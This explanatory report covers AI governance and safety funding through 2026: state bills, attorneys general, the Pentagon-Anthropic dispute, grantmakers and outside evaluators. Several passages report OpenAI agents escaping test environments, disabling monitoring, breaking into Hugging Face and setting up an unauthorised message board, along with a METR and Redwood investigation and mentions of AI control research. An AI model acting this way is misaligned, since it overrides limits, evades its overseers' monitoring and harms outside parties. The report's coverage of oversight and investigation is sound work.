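Both governors removed a legal ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous. Supporters of the decision can argue that nobody yet knows how to measure such a danger well enough for a court, and that a modest law is better than a vetoed one. But a fine of $1 million means little to a company with billions in revenue, so these laws work mainly by forcing companies to publish information that other people can use.

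Wiener and Bores deserve credit for spending two years writing, amending and defending these bills, which few other legislators would have done. Wiener's persistence probably mattered most after the veto, when he could easily have moved on to housing, the issue he is better known for.

One legislator can also block a proposal. In summer 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to prevent states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban with Senator Ted Cruz, then withdrew her support about a day later. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. No single vote decided that result, but Blackburn's withdrawal beforehand had left her colleagues little reason to defend the compromise.

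### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

A state attorney general can act without new legislation. OpenAI was especially exposed to such action because its parent was a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

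Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024, after reading news reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. She hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI needed both of them not to block the change. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) describes how they also used the opportunity to press the company about teenagers' safety, after the parents of a 16-year-old blamed ChatGPT for his suicide. Bonta told OpenAI what outcome he wanted but let the company decide how to achieve it.

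OpenAI's foundation kept control of the business, along with a safety committee that can halt a release. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains several other terms:

- On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the mission, or the loss of its right to appoint directors.
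- Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter.
- The foundation pays for any experts he hires to review those changes.

The notice period gives the attorney general three weeks to go to court before a change that would be hard to reverse, but it doesn't let him veto the change himself. He had more leverage before the deal, when a refusal could have held up tens of billions of dollars in investment. To block a change now, he has to show a judge that OpenAI broke a promise.

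Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, has since given some evidence to the contrary. He testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody at the company had resisted. His testimony was part of Musk's suit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, which the court dismissed.

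Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, acknowledges those delays in its review of whether OpenAI has kept its promises. But it found no public sign that the committee's part-time members have any staff. It also asks whether anyone had told the members that OpenAI's agents were escaping from their test environments in the months before the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody had, the committee had little chance to use its right to intervene that summer.

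In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to reopen the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta has since taken OpenAI to court over its conduct rather than its structure.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He argues that the company knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

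The complaint makes two claims. One is that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair competition, partly by misleading people about how safely it worked. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. The state wants a fine of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, that would be $200,000 per defendant, which OpenAI would barely notice. (A court might count many more, for instance one for every misled customer.)

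The court order Bonta wants is much more important. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says he is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. A judge in San Francisco might then have to decide how a frontier company tests its models, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

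Much of Bonta's case seems to rest on what OpenAI disclosed about its own failures, including agents that had disabled its monitoring, so the suit may discourage companies from being candid. Bonta could reply that SB 53 now requires reports of the most serious incidents, and that disclosing a failure shouldn't give a company immunity.

Other attorneys general have acted against OpenAI. At least eight states had already sued over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Florida was one of them, and its suit names Altman personally, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand for information about the July attack. If Bonta had held back, another state might well have sued over the attack.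 Nobody outside California and Delaware could have set terms for the restructuring, so Bonta and Jennings were much harder to replace in that case.

### Hegseth, Anthropic and the judges

In 2025, Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses".

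Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company thinks AI models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights. The Pentagon answered that a private company should not constrain military action, and that Anthropic's limits might disable a system in the middle of an operation. Reuters' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting in AI safety dispute* sets out both arguments.

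On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an enemy sabotage military systems, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth could instead have ended the contract and bought another company's model. In early March he made the designation formal under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and defence contractors could no longer use them in their work for the department.

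Days earlier, Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. A judge later noticed the apparent contradiction in treating a product as both essential to national security and a threat to it.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, heard the challenge to the designation under Section 3252 of the military procurement code. She suspended the designation on 26 March, writing that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" behind it (Gold and Cole, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s effort to ‘punish’ Anthropic*). She struck it down permanently on 27 August. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

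Lin found that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. The Pentagon had raised the company's risk level in an internal memorandum because of its dealings with the press. She also found that officials had misunderstood the technology, since Anthropic had no hidden access to models running on national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she accepted the Pentagon's right to choose any supplier, but not to impose such broad penalties on a supplier for its opinions.

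The designation under Section 4713, a federal law on buying information technology, went straight to an appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The decision depended on the word "manipulate", because Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao decided that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, however good its reasons. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", so Katsas could say he did not disagree with Lin's reading of that section.

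Lin thought Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial motive for the designation, but the appeals judges saw an ordinary contract dispute. They pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy for AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, as the words around it do, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

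Katsas and Rao each cast a deciding vote. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work, but doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

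Anthropic kept the two restrictions Hegseth had asked it to drop, and its valuation passed $900 billion during the dispute. Hegseth did get Claude removed from the Pentagon's systems, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts would probably have given in. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, every future defence secretary can threaten a company in the same way over safeguards it has trained into a model.

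### Who handles AI at the White House

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has been Trump's AI czar and head of the new Super Intelligence Force since 4 October 2026. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He regards AI as a national security issue and opposes a pause, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

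Three other officials lead the group with him:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.
- Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office and formerly a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who defended the action against Anthropic on television.

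The group has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend the federal government's role in overseeing it, so its advice is due in early 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group has already told AI companies to report incidents. Clayton is also running the White House's cybersecurity office until the Senate confirms a new director, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026).

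People in these jobs don't stay long. David Sacks, the first AI czar, left the post earlier in 2026. Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped the administration's AI action plan, announced in June that he was leaving too (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Sean Cairncross, the cybersecurity director, was carrying out a June order meant to give the government an earlier look at new models. He lost his job in November, soon after Stephen Miller became White House chief of staff (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). Clayton's authority also depends on one man's confidence in him.

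On 29 September, Trump had leading technology executives to lunch and signed an accord with Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

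Several companies had already promised much of this. The government's position changed more. Officials had distrusted outside evaluators, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes Trump's endorsement of external audits as a change of position.

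The companies and the task force met again on 3 December and set the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

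Each company hires its own auditor, who therefore has a reason not to upset the client. The accord may still gain some force indirectly. If a company publicly promises an audit and skips it, an attorney general could call the promise deceptive, as Bonta has done with OpenAI's earlier statements about safety.

### Officials in Brussels, London and Beijing

Outside China, the European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, restrict it or order it off the European market. Most of these powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, whose first director was Lucilla Sioli, investigates companies, but the commissioners formally decide on penalties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is the politician most directly involved. Fines can reach 3% of a company's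 worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53.

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more technical expertise than legal power. Its researchers test leading models, often before release, with the companies' permission. They can tell a company about a fault and warn ministers, but they can't block anything. In 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The technology secretary sets the institute's purpose. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and turned it towards crime and national security, away from subjects such as bias.

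In China, a developer needs state approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which Zhuang Rongwen took over in 2018, runs the security assessments and keeps the register of approved models. The process has focused more on political content than on loss of control. The agency answers to the Communist Party's leadership, so a few top officials could impose a slowdown faster than anyone in Washington or Brussels could.

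### How companies and campaigners reach officials

Officials can't examine every model themselves, so they depend on other people's advice. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry might bring about regulatory capture. The experts most often named four channels:

| Channel | What companies do | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
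| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly | 13 of 17 |
| Academic capture | Fund or direct research so that it suits them | 10 of 17 |
| Information management | Control what policymakers get to know | 9 of 17 |

These numbers count how many experts raised a channel, so they don't show how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample was small, at seventeen people, and they were talking mainly about the United States. People who study AI policy may also be quicker than most to attribute a decision to industry influence. The study doesn't establish that capture explains any particular outcome, and Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even if no one had lobbied him.

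He would still have known how much California gains from the industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The first promise in Bonta's memorandum with OpenAI is that the company will keep its headquarters in California. A company has little need to lobby a state that fears losing it, though Bonta's lawsuit a year later shows that this pressure has limits.

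At the White House, personal access counts for more. Trump took advice on AI from Sacks and from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Arab News' *Trump hails ‘morally binding’ AI self-regulation pledge*. Nvidia sells AI chips, so Huang had a direct interest in more AI development. Critics of the industry have less access and have to use other means. While the restructuring was under review, for example, civic groups sent letters to the attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, that gave them reasons to insist that the nonprofit stay in control.

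### The money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their owners can also try to influence who holds office. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited money if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports a single set of light national rules in place of many state laws. Its main funders were Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Meta put about $65 million into its own political committees, which focused on state races.

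The main group on the other side is Public First, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026. Leading the Future and Meta's committees together had about nine times as much at that point, though Public First was still raising money.

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked him over Palantir's work for the immigration authorities and contained little about AI, even though one of the group's backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. This makes sense if the spending was partly aimed at other legislators. A state senator thinking of writing the next RAISE Act has to consider whether it is worth facing millions of dollars of advertising on an unrelated subject.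 The attacks also helped Bores, who used them to raise money and to tell voters that the industry feared him.

Political spending on AI ran against public opinion. More than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails on AI, according to a Quinnipiac University poll that Eastland cites. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They have complained that the administration is too deferential to technology companies, and as the majority they can hold hearings and compel executives to testify. Passing a law is harder, because Trump opposes federal AI legislation and can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, as it does in California.

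## Who decides which safety research gets paid for?

Many of the experts who advise officials but don't work for an AI company depend on grants. A handful of donors, and the few dozen staff who choose grants for them, therefore influence which questions researchers outside the companies study, whom the field trains, and which organisations survive.

### How much money and how many people

Private funders gave roughly $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are sums of the figures for thirteen funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grant-making platform, last updated on 1 November. They exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

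| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% | Its staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | 13% | A small team under an OpenAI co-founder |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% | Wealthy donors, on its advice |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% | Its staff |
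| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | 5% | Its staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 3% | Donors, on the advice of part-time evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | Did not exist | $45 million | 2% | Donors, on the advice of part-time evaluators |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | 5% | Various |

The 2025 total is probably right to within $100 million. Manifund's figure for Coefficient adds up the public grants of two funds, while Coefficient reports $351 million for technical safety, security and training people for the field in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 2026 total is much less certain, because Manifund had to guess the OpenAI Foundation's figure, and Longview's is a target from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient supports other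 funders on the list. A 2026 total anywhere from $1.5 billion to $2 billion is plausible, which is less than Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX for one month of computing.

Estimates of the workforce are rougher. A tally of organisations' staff in September 2025 came to about 1,100 full-time jobs, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. About 110 were at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and around 1,000 were elsewhere. The tally relies partly on guesses from organisations' websites. It counts some institute staff who mostly study other things, but it also misses many academics and Chinese researchers, so the true number could easily be several hundred higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but she seems to have meant the companies'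 own staff.

Funding has more than tripled in one year, whereas technical jobs had been growing by about a fifth a year. Even if the outside workforce had doubled to 2,000 since the tally, this year's grants would come to more than $900,000 per person. Some of that pays for computing, and some grants cover several years, but money is probably no longer the main constraint for organisations that the largest funders like.

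### What a grant can change

Funders can pay for research that companies neglect, such as AI control, the work on untrusted models missing from Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by donations, pioneered the subject. Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025, and two Coefficient grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, have since recommended more than $70 million over two years.

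Redwood's expertise proved useful in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack with two researchers from METR, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in Smith's interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but the companies' own publications suggest he is right.

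Early grants can be small. In August 2023 four people, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies the inner workings of AI models. It later merged into Resolution, a new research organisation to which Coefficient has granted $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents this as evidence that small, fast grants work. But Manifund was raising money for more such grants and chose a success, so the example doesn't show how often they fail.

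Funders also decide whom the field trains. Short training programmes called fellowships will train an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the number who worked in the whole field in 2025. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and most train researchers. Yet organisations have trouble finding experienced managers and operations staff, so funders may have paid for too much research training.

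When a funder withdraws, newcomers can lose the money they need to enter the field. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5–6 million a year, mostly in small grants to individuals and new projects, but it gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has largely filled the gap this year with over a thousand small grants, but these came too late for anyone who needed $50,000 to get started in 2025.

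### Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. They leave most decisions about individual grants to Coefficient's staff. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up a safety institute.

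Coefficient has 43 grant staff on its AI teams, so each handles an average of about $23 million a year. Muehlhauser (2026), who was advertising jobs at the time, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He added that when a strong candidate turns Coefficient down, it often hires nobody instead, and the money goes unspent for another year. If so, a grantmaker is harder to replace than most people with much more senior titles.

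A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this, saying he could immediately name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million. The fund's part-time evaluators review applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars in grants. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient could use it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop using it.

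Muehlhauser answered that some of these organisations want money from someone other than Coefficient, some could spend more but Coefficient has better uses for the money, and some are waiting for staff to review them. He also said that the new recruits would spend most of their time working out which organisations should exist and finding people to found them. This takes much longer than answering applications, and Coefficient had closed one of its calls for proposals to free up time for this work.

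This change gives grantmakers more power over the research agenda, because a funder who recruits founders can start with its own ideas instead of only choosing among applicants' ideas. The people with this power also have similar backgrounds. Muehlhauser named four colleagues whom Coefficient had hired early in their careers, and another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

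Moskovitz and Tuna still set the outer limits on what gets funded. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient acknowledges that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. It says it can typically offer other donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make. Coefficient wrote this to attract donors, so the figure may be generous. But if it's even roughly right, some of the best work in the field is short of money because it doesn't suit Moskovitz and Tuna. Other donors are joining slowly. They gave over $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

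### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first funding round, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. Each evaluator estimates how much good every applicant would do with successive amounts of money. Software combines these estimates into suggested grants, and the donors make the final decisions. About 86% of the roughly $34 million recommended in 2025 was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

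In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second donor. Of the $63.1 million recommended in the main round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Moskovitz also promised about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Tallinn supports too. Because the same donors support more than one funder, the list of funders makes the sources of money look more diverse than they are.

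Tallinn wants to restrict AI more than most of the industry does. His priorities include speed limits on development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting frontier companies to inspect one another's security before they release models.

The fund has had trouble deciding how controversial its grantees may be. Its organisers admitted in September that confusion and delays had kept some applicants from getting money that evaluators had recommended. They also said they don't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October the fund withdrew a recommendation because of the researcher's public statements. A funder is entitled to choose whom it supports, but almost any effective campaign angers somebody, so campaigners who need this money have to guess how much controversy the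 fund will accept.

### The OpenAI Foundation and governments

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them or any way to apply, and it had publicly named only three people on Zaremba's team. Outsiders therefore can't tell which safety research the foundation supports, or whether any of it could embarrass OpenAI.

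Governments pay for much less research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has pooled over £27 million (roughly $35 million) for research on making models behave as people intend. Even if the project spent all of it in 2026, that would equal about 2% of the private total. Some of the money comes from companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but nobody has published how much each gave. In the United States, two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run a programme called AI Forge that offers each university-led team about $1.5 million for a year.

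Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is more than four times the size of the British pool. Berger told Smith that government institutes struggle to keep their staff, and that philanthropy can build expertise which regulators may later hire. Geoffrey Irving moved in the other direction, from chief scientist of the institute to leader of Resolution.

### What Anthropic's shares could add

Anthropic's listing could change all these proportions. Lichtenberg reports that each of its seven founders holds about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price of $83, each founder's pledge of 192 million shares is worth about $16 billion, or $112 billion for all seven. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. Together, the pledges and the fund come to about $182 billion, nearly a hundred times what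 private funders will give to AI safety this year.

Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $2.2 billion. At about $95, the later price in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, the same shares are worth $208 billion.

Most of this money will not reach safety research soon, and much of it never will. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, considers how much the donors can turn into cash, how fast they give it away, and what fraction goes to AI safety. If they could sell everything, gave away 10% a year, and devoted 5% of that to safety, the field would get about $910 million a year, or 1.5 times what it gets now. If they instead gave away 5% a year and devoted 1% of that to safety, it would get only $91 million a year.

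Pledges can also take many years to fulfill. A donor may first move shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the tax benefit immediately and lets the donor recommend recipients later. A founder can keep the votes on shares given away like this. Dario Amodei can still vote 4.6 million shares that such funds hold, according to Financial Express.

Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright and has not yet published the fund's rules. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the company says the fund will not pay for lobbying or political donations but may also make payments directly to groups of people. These details give little reason to expect much money for safety research.

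Anthropic's employees may matter more. According to TechCrunch estimates summarised by UA.News, they have pledged shares worth perhaps $23 billion, which the company will match with about $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of this will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism. Hundreds of separate donors could reduce Coefficient's influence over the field, but they could also increase it if they all ask Coefficient for advice. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

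### Dependence on the companies' wealth

If this money arrives, many of the people who are supposed to scrutinise AI companies will depend on those companies' shares for their pay. TNW points out that the budget for scrutiny would then shrink whenever the shares fell, perhaps just when scrutiny was most needed. Researchers might also hesitate to publish something that would hurt the company whose shares fund their salaries. DeVaan, who has studied how the ultra-rich give to charity, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies can't define their own charitable mission and that the public has to define it.

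Concentrated funding is a problem even without any conflict of interest. An organisation that Coefficient turns down has lost its chance at more than half of this year's money, and other funders may take the refusal as a bad sign. Researchers know this, so some will presumably choose projects they expect Coefficient to like.

Berger replies that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argues that governments move too slowly to build these safeguards and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He says philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical case but no majority of voters and no paying customers. That is a good argument for having private funders, but not for having a few dozen people choose what they fund.

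Coefficient has taken some precautions. It invests in a few for-profit AI companies but by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports. It also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards.

Redwood's investigation of OpenAI is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. TNW cites no sign that Redwood went easy on the company, but Redwood's money came from a Facebook fortune. A better test would be whether researchers paid by Anthropic's founders are equally hard on Anthropic. Tallinn's record is more encouraging because he supports speed limits and off-switches that would bind a company he invested in. The evaluators at Lightcone Commons also include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think nobody should be building superintelligent AI.

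Some funders avoid AI wealth. Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. Humanity AI, a coalition that includes the Ford and MacArthur foundations, plans to spend $500 million over five years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, so only part of that money would count as AI safety funding. Together the two might spend $200 million a year, which could fund a fair number of critics but could not replace Coefficient. Astralis also doesn't accept unsolicited applications, so a critic who has fallen out with the other funders can't simply ask it for a grant.

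## What influence do scientists, evaluators and campaigners have from outside?

Grants pay the salaries of many people who scrutinise AI companies, but they don't oblige the companies to listen. An outsider with no vote, contract or legal power has to persuade either the company or someone who has power over it. Scientists rely on their reputations, evaluators on the access companies give them, and campaigners on publicity and organised support.

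### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer, though he said Google had acted responsibly. He won a Nobel prize in physics in 2024, and that December he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

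People took Hinton seriously because he had helped invent the technology and gained little by criticising it. But LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, thinks Hinton's fears are absurd, so a politician can't tell who is right from their awards alone.

In 2024, Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, urged support for SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred dangerous AI releases. Li Fei-Fei, an equally famous computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and made Li one of the three leaders of the group that advised him on what to do instead.

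Bengio had more success with a reference work, the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about 100 experts review the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Governments asked him to chair it after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Li's group used it for the definition of artificial general intelligence in its March 2025 draft, which Transformer quotes in *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 1047, called the draft brilliant and said he was considering which of its recommendations to put into SB 53. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, also thought the draft was good.

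This is a documented route from a scientific review to a state law, but a narrow one. The quoted passage borrows only a definition, and the group could have found its ideas about whistleblowers and incident reports in many other places. Bengio's report also makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for people who disagree about policy to cite, but limits its influence on them. Bengio and his colleagues published an early update in October 2025 because the subject moves too quickly for a yearly edition, as they explained in an article listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

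Russell, who co-wrote the textbook many AI researchers learned from, has worked with governments more directly. He co-chairs an expert group on the future of AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei. He asked for several measures, including a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Congress has passed no such rule, and three years after Russell warned of this danger, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

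### What METR could see at OpenAI

Outside evaluators can learn things that a famous scientist can't, but only if a company lets them. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI a list of questions about whether METR's measurements could be trusted. The answers increased METR's confidence in its results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This method works only if the company answers truthfully.

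METR got much deeper access after the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved incomplete. They describe the terms in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

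They received about 1,300 unredacted agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include:

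- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, or its repairs to them, were good enough

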